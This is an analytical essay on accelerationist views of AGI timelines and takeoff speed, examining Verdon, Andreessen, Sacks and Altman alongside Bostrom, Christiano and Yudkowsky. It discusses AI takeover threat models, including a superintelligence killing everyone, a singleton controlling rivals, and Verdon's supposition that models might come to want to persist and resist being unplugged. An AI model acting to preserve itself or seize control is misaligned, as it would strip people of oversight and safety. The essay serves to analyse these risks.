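# Accelerationist hopes for imminent AGI and the denial of fast takeoff

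## What do "soon", "fast" and "sudden" mean in arguments about AGI?

Accelerationists think artificial intelligence (AI) should be developed faster, or at least without restraint. Many of them expect and welcome AI that transforms the economy, science and perhaps humanity itself. Many also dismiss the warning that this transformation could happen too fast for people to control. Whether these opinions are consistent depends on what "soon", "fast" and "sudden" mean, and people on every side use the words loosely. Most of the argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly all of that work.

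The best-known accelerationists belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that treats faster technological growth as a good in itself. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user under the pseudonym Beff Jezos introduced it in May 2022. Journalists later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) grounded the movement in thermodynamics, claiming that life began because matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings. Studio Dirt quotes a statement that e/acc's purpose is "to maximize the probability of the technocapital singularity", a runaway growth of technology and markets together. Adherents generally consider the risk of human extinction from AI negligible, and they trust competition among many AI systems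 more than they trust regulators. Other accelerationists want equally fast growth but don't use the e/acc label.

The AI safety side consists of researchers, funders and writers who think advanced AI could escape human control and want that problem solved before AI becomes very capable. They disagree about how the danger would arrive. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) describes two schools. People around the funder Open Philanthropy expect a gradual rise with many competing actors, which humanity might well survive. People around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect a single system to rise suddenly and catastrophically. The usual spokesman for the gradual view is Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and for the sudden view, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. So a person can completely reject Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI will advance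 and still be very worried about the danger.

### Timelines

A timeline is the time from now until AGI arrives. A number of years means little unless the speaker says what would count as arrival. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy uses a demanding standard, AI that could automate all cognitive tasks. Others use "AGI" for much weaker systems, such as one that handles most office work under supervision.

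Some writers doubt that the arrival of AGI will be a single event that can be dated. Barnett (2020) collected the definitions then in use in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* and reported that the economist Robin Hanson doesn't see AGI as an invention made at a particular moment. Hanson treats AI as an input to the economy, somewhat like electricity. Tobias Baumann expects AI to surpass people in some fields well before others, so that no single threshold marks "human level". He would track the share of economic activity that autonomous AI systems carry out.

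The choice of which event to call AGI also changes how long the period after it seems, so people who expect the same events can sound like opponents. Suppose two people agree that AI will be able to do most desk work under supervision in 2028 and all intellectual work in 2034, and that superintelligence will follow in 2036. If one of them calls the 2028 system AGI, that person has a short timeline and expects superintelligence eight years after AGI. If the other reserves the name for the 2034 system, that person's timeline is six years longer, but the expected gap between AGI and superintelligence is only two years.

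### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from about human level to far beyond it, or from modest to overwhelming effects on the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a standard classification in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measured the time from a roughly human-level system to strong superintelligence, which Barnett quotes him as defining as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom cared about the length because of what people could do in the meantime. Over decades, governments could react, and engineers could test each stronger system before building the next. If takeoff lasted only hours, the outcome would depend almost entirely on how the leading project had set up its system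 beforehand.

Bostrom also offered a simple equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, reproduces:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort going into the next. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly.

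That equation does not include the calendar date, and an opinion about when the process starts does not settle how long it lasts. In the short essay *Superintelligence*, which shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) wrote that human-level AI did not seem imminent and might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries. But he thought the step from there to superintelligence would probably be much quicker, and described one scenario in which it took weeks or hours. Many accelerationists believe the reverse, that AGI is close and the takeoff will be long.

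Davidson measures takeoff from an earlier point than Bostrom does. He counts the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. By that measure, much of the takeoff happens before AGI exists. Davidson's figure of a few years and Bostrom's of a few hours therefore cover different periods and aren't directly comparable.

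In 2018, Christiano proposed a test based on world output that avoids the words "human-level" and "superintelligent". The research group AI Impacts quotes it in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year doubling. If no complete four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling, the takeoff is fast. Barnett adds that output might never double within a year, and calls this "no takeoff".

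Doubling output in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling it in one year requires 100%. The world economy now grows a little under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. If growth climbed to 15%, 20%, 25% and 35% in successive years and then to 100%, output would have multiplied by about 2.3 in the four years before the 100% year, so the takeoff would count as slow. If growth instead went straight from 3% to 100%, output would have risen by only an eighth in the preceding four years, and the takeoff would count as fast.

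AI Impacts checked the same pattern against estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. They looked for periods in which output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. They found only two, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Records for those millennia are sparse. The Industrial Revolution was not one of the two, so it was slow by Christiano's standard.

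### What a "slow" takeoff would be like

A slow takeoff in this sense is still extremely fast by ordinary standards. In Christiano's scenario, output doubles in four years, which would take about 25 years at the present rate, and then doubles again in one year.

The reasoning behind the prediction also implies large effects early on. According to Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, people who can build an impressive machine could probably have built a slightly worse but still impressive one a little earlier. AI that can double the economy in four years should come before AI that can double it in one. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano contrasts this with a fast takeoff in which, as he describes it, weaker systems matter little next to the real AGI, and growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

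Two years before superintelligence, on the fast view, the economy could look much as it does today, and conventional opinion could still place transformative AI decades away. On Christiano's view, AI would already have upended the economy, and governments would be dealing with the consequences. Relative to the arrival of superintelligence, a slow takeoff therefore brings larger effects sooner, although Yudkowsky disputes that way of putting it. If Christiano is right, people would get warnings and a chance to learn from weaker systems. Someone who cites him to show that nothing dramatic will happen for a long time has misread him.

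### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Here, "impact takeoff" means the rise in world output, which measures what AI changes outside the laboratory, and "capability takeoff" means the rise in what AI systems can do. The impact takeoff may well lag behind the capability takeoff. Alexander explains that when Davidson writes that AI could automate a task, he means that it is clever enough to do so. Businesses still have to adapt it and supply the equipment, and even a brilliant AI cannot do plumbing until somebody connects it to a robot body.

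Yudkowsky thinks AI could become dangerous before it has much effect on economic output. In 2021 he wrote that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so designing one in an hour would make little difference. He also thinks regulators might keep practical self-driving cars off the road for years. In his main scenario, economic growth stays around 5% a year until a superintelligence kills everyone, and someone watching for Christiano's four-year doubling of output would see nothing unusual beforehand. Christiano expects commercial pressure to bring weaker systems into use well before that point.

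Impact can also surge while the technology follows a steady trend, a possibility that *A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises. In an invented example, AI starts at one thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. Total output rises by about 4% in the first year and 12% in the second. Early in the third year, a twelve-month period begins in which total output doubles, after growing by only about 26% over the previous four years. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though the AI sector stayed on its trend throughout. The sector was at first too small for its growth to be noticeable in the total.

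Accelerationists and their critics often argue about different things. "Companies will take years to adopt this" is a claim about impact. It may well be true, but it gives little reason to think that progress inside the laboratories will be slow, particularly if the laboratories are the quickest to adopt the technology.

### Discontinuity

A discontinuity is a jump well above the previous trend, not a steep but smooth rise. Katja Grace of AI Impacts measures its size by how many years progress at the old pace would have taken to produce the same improvement. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) applied this measure to 37 technological trends. She and her colleagues found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress in one step, and five that delivered between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten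 years, but the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to support firm conclusions about them. Grace warns that much of the data is unreliable and that the method involves many judgements, but she expects the broad outline of the results to hold.

Nuclear weapons are her most striking case. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, or two doublings. The Nagasaki bomb reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT, about eleven more doublings. Those would have taken some 5,600 years at the old pace of one doubling every five centuries. AI Impacts, in *AI Timelines*, puts the figure at about 7,000. Extrapolating the same thousand years with a straight line would instead give around three million years, so the size of a jump depends heavily on which curve is fitted to past progress.

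For some events, the size of the jump depends on which curve you compare them with. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace calculates that it was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But ship sizes had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend. World output over the last 10,000 years also fits a hyperbola, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes trends of this kind as "continuous, but fast". People who expect AI to extend that curve can therefore predict an explosion in growth and deny any discontinuity without contradicting themselves.

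Whether progress looks sudden depends just as much on which quantity is measured. Aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903, but they could not cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. When Alcock and Brown did it, in about sixteen hours, their average speed was around four times that of the fastest liners. The record speed for crossing the ocean jumped because aircraft could now fly far enough. AI could similarly improve smoothly on a technical measure while something people care about more changes suddenly.

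### Four futures

The dates in this table are invented. Each entry gives the year in which superintelligence arrives.

| | One-year takeoff | Fifteen-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in 2028 | 2029 | 2043 |
| AGI in 2045 | 2046 | 2060 |

An accelerationist can consistently expect a short timeline to AGI and a slow takeoff, and may still expect superintelligence sooner than someone who believes in a fast takeoff. For example, a person who expects AGI in 2028 and a fifteen-year takeoff expects superintelligence in 2043, three years earlier than someone who expects AGI in 2045 and a one-year takeoff.

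When AGI arrives and how quickly superintelligence follows determine when people have time to act. If AGI arrives in 2045 and superintelligence in 2046, people have nearly two decades to prepare but only a year to learn from human-level systems. If AGI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence in 2043, they have little time to prepare but fifteen years to learn. Suppose that noticing a problem, agreeing on a response and carrying it out takes five years. A fifteen-year takeoff then allows three rounds of correction if the change is spread fairly evenly, while a one-year takeoff allows none, whether it begins in 2028 or 2045.

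The labels also depend on whose definitions are used. Under Bostrom's classes, the one-year takeoff is moderate, though most people would call it fast, and the fifteen-year takeoff falls between his "years" and his "decades". Christiano's test cannot classify any of the four without a further assumption about output. The dates can be combined freely in a table, but the combinations may not be equally likely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more probable if AGI comes early, partly because only a handful of leading laboratories would have to coordinate.

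None of the four entries specifies whether progress is smooth. In the future where AGI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence in 2029, an index of AI capability might already have been doubling every month before AGI. If it keeps doubling monthly, it ends the year about 4,100 times higher without leaving its trend, so by Grace's measure there is no discontinuity. Alternatively, the index might have been doubling once a year until a new training method multiplied it by 4,100 overnight, which is twelve years of progress in one step. Both histories fit inside a one-year takeoff, but only the overnight change is sudden. Alexander compares a smooth takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous from each millimetre to the next but which nobody should try to ski down.

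A smooth and short takeoff can also follow a long wait. A commenter on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* imagines that training the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations and training superintelligence takes 10³⁴. Developers might need a long time to reach the first figure, but the second is only about three times larger, and in the commenter's example they reach it a year later.

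A jump does not necessarily begin a takeoff. In Grace's data, the height of the tallest human structure rose from five metres to thirteen over seven thousand years, then jumped to 62.5 metres with the Pyramid of Djoser. Within about a century the Egyptians had reached 146.5 metres, but nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later.

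## What do accelerationists celebrate, and what do they assume about its speed?

Accelerationists have written far more about why technological growth is good than about how long it will take. Verdon gave e/acc its theory. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took a similar message to a much larger audience. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has argued for light regulation of AI from inside the government. The three want similar policies but have not all made the same claims about AGI or takeoff.

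### The future they want

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022), Verdon and bayeslord treat AI as the latest stage of a thermodynamic process that they say began with life and went on to produce intelligence, companies and states. They count capitalism as a form of intelligence too, because it moves resources to whichever organisations make use of them. They say they want to hasten the "asymptotic limit" of this process, the technocapital singularity. They give no date for it, and "asymptotic limit" could describe either growth that approaches infinity at a particular date or growth that slows forever as it nears a ceiling.

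The e/acc writers don't much mind whether humans are the ones who spread to the stars. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning the living tissue in which minds have run so far. Verdon, a self-described post-humanist, thinks intelligence will have to move into other materials to spread that far. Someone who accepts machine successors has less reason to fear a loss of human control.

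In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) borrows the idea of a "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land and lists the two people who wrote the e/acc notes among his patron saints. But unlike Verdon, who treats human control as optional, Andreessen calls the machine pro-human and insists that people will always be the masters of technology.

Verdon measures progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in December 2023 that a Type I civilisation produces as much power as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and that a Type II civilisation harnesses the sun's whole output. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth receives nearly 9,000 times that from the sun. If energy use grew by 3% a year, humanity would reach Type I in about three centuries and Type II in about a thousand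 years. So a person could celebrate progress on this scale without expecting anything unusual in their own lifetime.

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Fridman reads out four of e/acc's nearer-term goals from an early e/acc post: more energy, growth in population and the economy, AGI, and travel to other planets and stars. The post describes AGI as "the single greatest force multiplier in human history". Verdon, who founded the movement, goes on to explain its aims without disowning any of the four goals.

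A tendency in nature does not oblige anyone to help it along. A commenter on the 2022 notes illustrates this with an imaginary doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back in the ecosystem.

### Why they would leave the system alone

In the notes, Verdon and bayeslord also argue against control from above. They start from a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They apply this to companies, technologies and policies, and conclude that a society that tries more things adapts faster. They say regulators use crude models that follow consequences for only a step or two, in a system too chaotic to steer. In their view, even a state that watched everybody could not steer it, and corruption at the top would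 spread through everything below.

They say only that suppressing variety is counter-productive "on sufficiently long timescales", because an adaptive system needs time to overtake a static one, and they do not say how much. If a market takes ten years to outperform a regulator, this argument gives no reason to worry less about a danger that develops in six months. Fisher's theorem does not help either, since it describes how quickly a population changes and not whether anyone can keep up.

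Verdon gave Fridman a more practical account of how markets would keep AI safe. He argued that whoever deploys an AI system is, or should be, liable for what it does, so businesses will avoid unreliable AI. Independent auditors will emerge because buyers want proof of reliability, and people will keep running the models they find useful, much as they bred wolves into dogs. Fridman asked about a middle ground between stopping and going at full speed, and Verdon replied that "the market will exhibit caution". When Fridman objected that buyers lack information and some sellers act in bad faith, Verdon answered that free speech and the free flow of information would let people converge on good technologies.

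This is a reasonable description of how markets deal with faulty products, but every step takes time. Somebody has to deploy the system, somebody else has to notice the harm, and customers or courts have to respond. The harm also has to be small enough that the responsible firm can pay for it and customers survive it.

Verdon compares a decentralised society to quantum error correction, a technique from his own field in which engineers spread information across many fragile quantum bits so that a fault in a few of them does no lasting damage. A decoder detects each fault, predicts how it has spread and corrects it. But he told Fridman that the method works only if the quantum bits are good enough. Below that threshold, adding more of them introduces more errors than it removes. Verdon did not say where a market's threshold might lie, but presumably there is one, at which new harms appear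 faster than firms and customers can deal with the old ones.

In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he said he had once favoured decentralisation alone but now thought some central direction was useful, from something like the Federal Reserve, which makes a single choice for the whole economy and leaves the rest to companies. He said AI might eventually need some regulation, but he preferred none "until we figure out" how the technology works. Waiting makes sense on the assumption that AI will develop slowly enough for people to understand it before it does serious harm.

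Andreessen relies on markets in much the same way. He writes in the manifesto that when buyers don't show up, sellers learn or leave the market, and that markets prevent monopolies and cartels. He dismisses the danger from AI on different grounds in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm a16z published in June 2023. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* (Guzman, 2023) describes that piece as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. In it, Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He says it isn't alive, evolution has not prepared it to fight for survival, and it will no more develop goals than a toaster will.

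He also complains that people who fear extinction offer no testable hypothesis and no way to tell when the danger is getting close. He likens them to an apocalyptic cult and suggests that some serve as cover for companies that want regulation to keep out competitors. His demand for a test is fair, but the cult comparison and the alleged motives have no bearing on whether the danger is real.

Andreessen argues that AI cannot have goals, and calls the idea that it could turn on people a category error. If he is right, AI would not turn on people at any speed, so he has no need to deny a fast takeoff. Verdon is less sure, and treats the possibility as a matter of how engineers design the machines. He told Hsu that current models have little or no interest in preserving themselves, because they start up with some notes, do a bit of work and shut down. If that changes, he said, they may come to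 want to persist, and humans who threaten to unplug them could provoke a conflict.

### How fast they expect it to go

Andreessen emphasizes speed. In June 2023 he wrote that AI "will accelerate very quickly from here – if we let it". In his manifesto that October he wrote that "we are poised for an intelligence takeoff" and endorsed what the inventor Ray Kurzweil calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that technological advances speed up further advances. Andreessen defines accelerationism as the deliberate effort to make sure this law is fulfilled. In January 2026 his firm reissued a 2023 podcast discussion of the manifesto.

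Stated that way, the law fits both exponential and hyperbolic growth. Something that starts at 100 and grows exponentially by 10% a year gains 10 in the first year, 11 in the second and about 12 in the third. Its yearly gains keep rising even though its percentage growth rate stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate also keeps rising.

Andreessen also wants to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He doesn't specify how each would increase the other, and their growth depends on that. If each adds to the other at a rate proportional to its own size, both eventually grow exponentially. If each instead raises the other's percentage growth rate, then in theory both reach infinity at a finite date.

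Andreessen comes closest to describing a takeoff in a passage about jobs in the essay from a16z. He imagines machines replacing all existing human labour. Productivity would then grow at a "takeoff rate" far beyond any historical precedent, and prices would fall to almost nothing. This would be an impact takeoff on a huge scale. He presents it as a hypothetical, to show that even total automation would create new demand and new work. Although he doesn't forecast such explosive growth, the passage shows that he would welcome it.

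One line of the manifesto, "We believe change only happens on the margin", sounds more gradual. Economists use "the margin" for small steps away from the current position. Andreessen immediately adds that a lot of change across a very large margin can have big results. On this reading, he expects many small steps rather than a single leap, but he doesn't say how quickly they would follow one another.

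Andreessen's moral argument, however, depends on how fast AI improves. He writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". A year's delay would lead to far more deaths if AI is about to transform medicine than if it will improve medicine slowly. So the more weight he puts on the harm of delay, the more he commits himself to the view that AI will have large effects soon.

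In 2023, Fridman asked Verdon whether one company might make a big leap, keep its methods secret and dominate the market. Verdon replied, "I don't know if I believe in fast takeoff", and said he did not expect a hyperbolic singularity, which would arrive within a finite time. He thought progress was "just one big exponential". In his view, success in AI creates value, which attracts more people, money and intelligence to the research and so produces more success. He compared the process to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

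Later in the conversation he gave a physical reason. Nothing can expand faster than light, and physics limits growth in other ways too, so no quantity can become infinite at a finite date. He expected a "diagonal sort of asymptote" instead. Taken literally, that means a curve that settles into a straight line, gaining the same amount every year, which is far slower than exponential growth. He may have been picturing a logarithmic chart, where an exponential is a diagonal line.

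A fast takeoff does not require infinite growth, which physics rules out. A process could follow a hyperbola through many doublings and level off only when it met a physical limit. Even Bostrom's fast takeoff covers a large but finite distance. Verdon offered little reason to expect physical limits to constrain growth early, beyond citing the limits themselves and remarking that nanobots are harder to build than his opponents think. Exponential growth can also be fast or slow, depending on the doubling time, and he gave no figure for it.

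In the 2026 interview he was more scornful of sudden self-improvement and less confident of steady growth. He still called AI "an exponential technology", one that can improve both itself and people. But he mocked AI safety advocates for supposing that a system at human level would improve itself overnight. He said they had not understood optimisation or the thermodynamic limits on computing. He also expected a pause. Companies can build only so many nuclear reactors to power their chips, so the industry may settle into a "local optimum", where no small change brings an improvement even though better solutions exist elsewhere. Progress would then follow an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat.

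After that, he thinks, computers built on different physical principles will start another cycle. His company, Extropic, makes such computers, and he admitted that he was biased. Unlike in 2023, he was predicting that growth would flatten for a while and then take off again when the hardware changes. Near-term progress would then be slower than under a single exponential, but a jump would still be possible.

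### The coordinate singularity

Verdon's most distinctive argument about jumps draws on the physics of black holes. In the interview with Manifold, he said that AGI, and the singularity people associate with it, are only a "coordinate singularity".

In physics this means a place where the mathematics breaks down although nothing is wrong with the place itself. The North Pole is a familiar example. Every line of longitude meets there, so the pole has no longitude of its own, but the ice is quite ordinary. The standard equations for a black hole that does not rotate contain the term

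1 / (1 − R/r)

where r is, roughly, distance from the centre and R is the radius of the horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. At the horizon r equals R, so the denominator is zero and the term becomes infinite. Physicists can remove this infinity by choosing other coordinates. To an observer far away, a falling object seems to slow down and never quite cross the horizon, but someone falling into a large black hole would pass through without noticing anything special. Only at the centre, where r is zero, do the equations give an infinite curvature that no change of coordinates can remove.

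Verdon applies this to intelligence. He says people have mapped it along human dimensions, so human level looks like a special point. He expects passing that point to feel smooth from the inside, with much work left afterwards. Machines still lack the physical skills needed for fully capable robots, and after those come biology and then matter at the quantum scale. He had made a similar point to Fridman in 2023, saying he disliked the term AGI because it makes human intelligence the standard for all intelligence, as astronomers once put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

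This is a good argument against a discontinuity at human level, and it resembles Baumann's view that AI will pass people in different fields at different times. But it does not show how long the passage takes. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has a mass of about four million suns, and a traveller who crossed its horizon smoothly would reach the real singularity within little more than a minute. Verdon called the horizon "the point of no return", and said that the singularity in the middle was "a different story". Someone worried about correcting mistakes would find little reassurance in a boundary that people can cross without noticing and cannot cross back over.

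Verdon's hopes for his company, Extropic, also fit poorly with smooth progress. He spoke of getting "10,000 times more intelligence per watt", which is a little over thirteen doublings. If the efficiency of AI hardware had been doubling every two years, a new chip that delivered this gain would represent about 27 years of progress in one step, a substantial discontinuity by Grace's measure. Verdon made a roughly similar estimate, saying that without his early optimism the technology might not have appeared for another 20 years. Extropic may fall short, and factories would need time to produce the chips in large numbers. But he cannot rely heavily on the energy limits of present hardware to argue against a fast takeoff when he expects to remove most of those limits.

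### Rivals, open models and the singleton

In 2023 Verdon's main answer to the danger of a runaway leader was competition. He wanted capabilities to be roughly balanced, with open models, which anyone can download and modify, trailing "not too far behind" the best private ones, so that no company could dominate the rest. Fridman hoped that if one firm did monopolise AGI, another would spring up to compete with it. Verdon replied that this had been the case so far, and listed OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral.

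Verdon did not claim that this balance was guaranteed. When Fridman suggested that AGI might turn out like nuclear weapons, with engineering barriers that only one player could overcome, he said, "That's what we're trying to avoid". He pointed to bottlenecks in hardware supply: Nvidia dominates AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML makes the lithography machines the factories need. He also thought the need to concentrate computing power and data was pushing AI towards centralisation for the moment, but expected a correction later. He was working for close competition, partly by building a different kind of chip.

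A close follower provides less protection when progress is faster. Suppose open models are always six months behind the leader. If an index of AI capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 64. Verdon's remedy for a fast takeoff therefore works best if takeoff is slow, and people who favor the remedy need a separate reason to expect a slow takeoff.

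By July 2026 he was more worried. Manifold reports him as saying that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI capabilities, because whoever is ahead could model everyone else's behaviour and control them. He accused Anthropic of being obsessed with a singleton, a single AI system with no effective rival, and said the company seemed to be "on the edge of creating it". He argued that Anthropic's recent dispute with the US government would not have arisen if OpenAI and xAI had also had models in the class of Anthropic's Mythos. He was now complaining that rivals had not caught up, although in 2023 he had cited the appearance of new rivals as evidence that competition works.

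Verdon could reply that a singleton doesn't require a fast takeoff. In the nightmare he described to Hsu, safety advocates frighten the public, a world government absorbs the leading laboratories, and the authorities deny everyone else access to AI. People create this singleton by political means, which could take decades. He also thinks that dwelling on this outcome makes it more likely, since people tend to steer towards the futures they imagine. But his complaint about Mythos concerned one company's technical lead. If such a lead can bring a company to the edge of a singleton, the central question is how long rivals need to catch up, and he has not said how long they have.

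That month he also discussed a "machine god" with roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, and called a singleton suboptimal. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes an earlier post in which he told people who were building an artificial god in the human image that e/acc was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

He had told Fridman why he thinks centralised control works badly. If all 10,000 employees of a company reported directly to the chief executive, even an AI in that job would struggle to take in the information and direct everyone. Organisations therefore build layers. Programmers revise their code within the day, a manager checks on each of them perhaps once a week, and people higher up watch more of the company at longer intervals. A system without such layers also stops completely if its head fails.

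Even if he is right that a singleton would run the world inefficiently, we can't infer from that whether the transition would take an afternoon or fifty years. Inefficient monopolies also arise and sometimes last, particularly when they can prevent competitors from forming. Verdon's layers raise a question of timing as well. A manager who checks on a team once a week can correct a week's worth of mistakes. If the team uses AI to do a year's work between checks, the manager will find a year's worth of mistakes.

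### Whom the charge fits

Critics accuse accelerationists of cheering for imminent AGI while denying that it could get out of hand quickly. The first half of this accusation fits Verdon fairly well if "AGI" means very capable AI in general. His movement lists AGI among its goals, and in 2026 he wanted human-level AI to be available to everybody. But he gives no date for AGI, dislikes the term and expects a pause in the current boom. The second half fits him better, because he doubted a fast takeoff in 2023 and ridiculed the idea of overnight self-improvement in 2026.

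Andreessen, by contrast, is plainly excited about something he considers close, although in his manifesto he writes of an "intelligence takeoff" and never of AGI. He does not deny there that the takeoff could be fast, and he seems to hope it will be. His critics have to argue with him about whether AI could have dangerous goals and whether markets could correct them in time.

Sacks is a poor example of someone who celebrates imminent AGI, since he calls AGI overhyped. In an August 2025 post he also rejected a rapid takeoff, which is consistent with that view. Someone who thinks AGI is a long way off can still favour rapid development for commercial reasons, whether or not they are right about AGI.

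The entries for Andreessen below come from his two 2023 essays, and those for Sacks from the August 2025 post alone.

| | Expects transformation soon | Denies fast takeoff | Denies a jump | Relies on later correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdon | In part: "exponential technology", but no date, and a pause first | Doubtful in 2023; mocks overnight self-improvement in 2026 | Yes, at human level | Yes: liability, competition and open models |
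| Andreessen | Yes: "poised for an intelligence takeoff" | Not stated | In part: change happens "on the margin" | Yes: market discipline |
| Sacks | Not stated; calls AGI overhyped | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |

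## Can AGI be close and takeoff still be slow?

Someone can expect AGI soon and a slow takeoff afterwards without contradiction. Suppose developers build AGI in 2028, superintelligence requires 100,000 times as much computing power as AGI, and developers can only triple their computing power each year. Superintelligence then arrives about ten and a half years after AGI.

It is harder to say whether the combination is likely, because whatever makes AGI come early also affects the speed of takeoff. If intelligence is easier to build than people thought, superintelligence may be easy too. If developers got there early by using every available chip, they may have few spare chips for a sudden leap. OpenAI based part of its early strategy on the hope that spare chips would be scarce.

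### The safest quadrant

The best-known defence of short timelines with a slow takeoff is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in February 2023. Altman compared four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoffs, and wrote that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest. A slow takeoff would give them time to solve the safety problem by experiment and give society time to adapt. He thought short timelines made a slow takeoff more likely, because AI developers would find it easier to coordinate and there would be "less of a compute overhang".

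OpenAI planned to release increasingly powerful systems and learn from each, so that nobody would face a problem with only "one shot to get it right". Altman repeated the matrix and this reasoning to Lex Fridman. *What can we learn from Lex Fridman’s interview with Sam Altman?* objects that reducing the number of one-shot problems is not enough unless none remain.

In the same essay, Altman wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own development might cause major changes surprisingly quickly. He expected the final stages of the transition to be quick even if it started slowly, and thought the leading developers might have to agree to slow down at critical moments. Anyone who cites the quadrant as a forecast of gentle progress is leaving out these passages.

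### The overhang argument

A compute overhang is a stock of computing power that developers could quickly switch to AI but haven't yet. Chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful whether or not anyone knows how to build AGI. Suppose someone discovers how to build it today, each copy needs 10,000 chips, and the world has ten million suitable chips. At most 1,000 copies can run at once. Now suppose instead that nobody works on AGI for twenty years, and then someone makes the same discovery. If the price of computing power has halved every two and a half years, the same money buys 256 times as much, enough for 256,000 copies. That many artificial researchers could presumably improve AI much faster than 1,000 could.

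Building AGI early might slow the takeoff, because a company that wanted more copies or a much larger model would have to wait for others to build chip factories, data centres and power stations. A long ban on large training runs could speed it up, since chips would accumulate during the ban and developers would catch up in a burst when it ended.

Defenders of short timelines with slow takeoff also argue that a year during takeoff is more useful for safety than a year before it, because researchers can test safety methods on powerful systems and legislators tend to act only after they have seen a problem. They concede that a long timeline followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, but they doubt that waiting would lead to a slow takeoff.

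The comparison is weak because my twenty-year example doesn't fit most forecasts of late AGI, which describe a world where people work hard throughout and AGI proves difficult. In that world, people would use new chips as factories produced them, so little overhang would build up. But a very early AGI could come with a large overhang. If developers succeed after spending far less than they could, they can follow up with a far bigger training run within months.

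Building AGI earlier makes takeoff slower only if it uses up whatever would otherwise have allowed a jump. If everyone on Earth hibernated for twenty years, AGI would come twenty years later and takeoff would be just as fast. If a century of progress in every field happened overnight, AGI might arrive tomorrow with an extremely fast takeoff.

Altman's critics say he then worked to enlarge the overhang himself. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise as much as $7 trillion for chip production, and by one critic's count OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. If a chip shortage is holding takeoff back, someone who wants a slow takeoff should not try to end the shortage.

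A fair reply is that an overhang consists of unused computing power, and AI companies put new chips to work almost at once. They also learn what each larger system can do as they scale up, so growth is more continuous than if the chips had been stockpiled.

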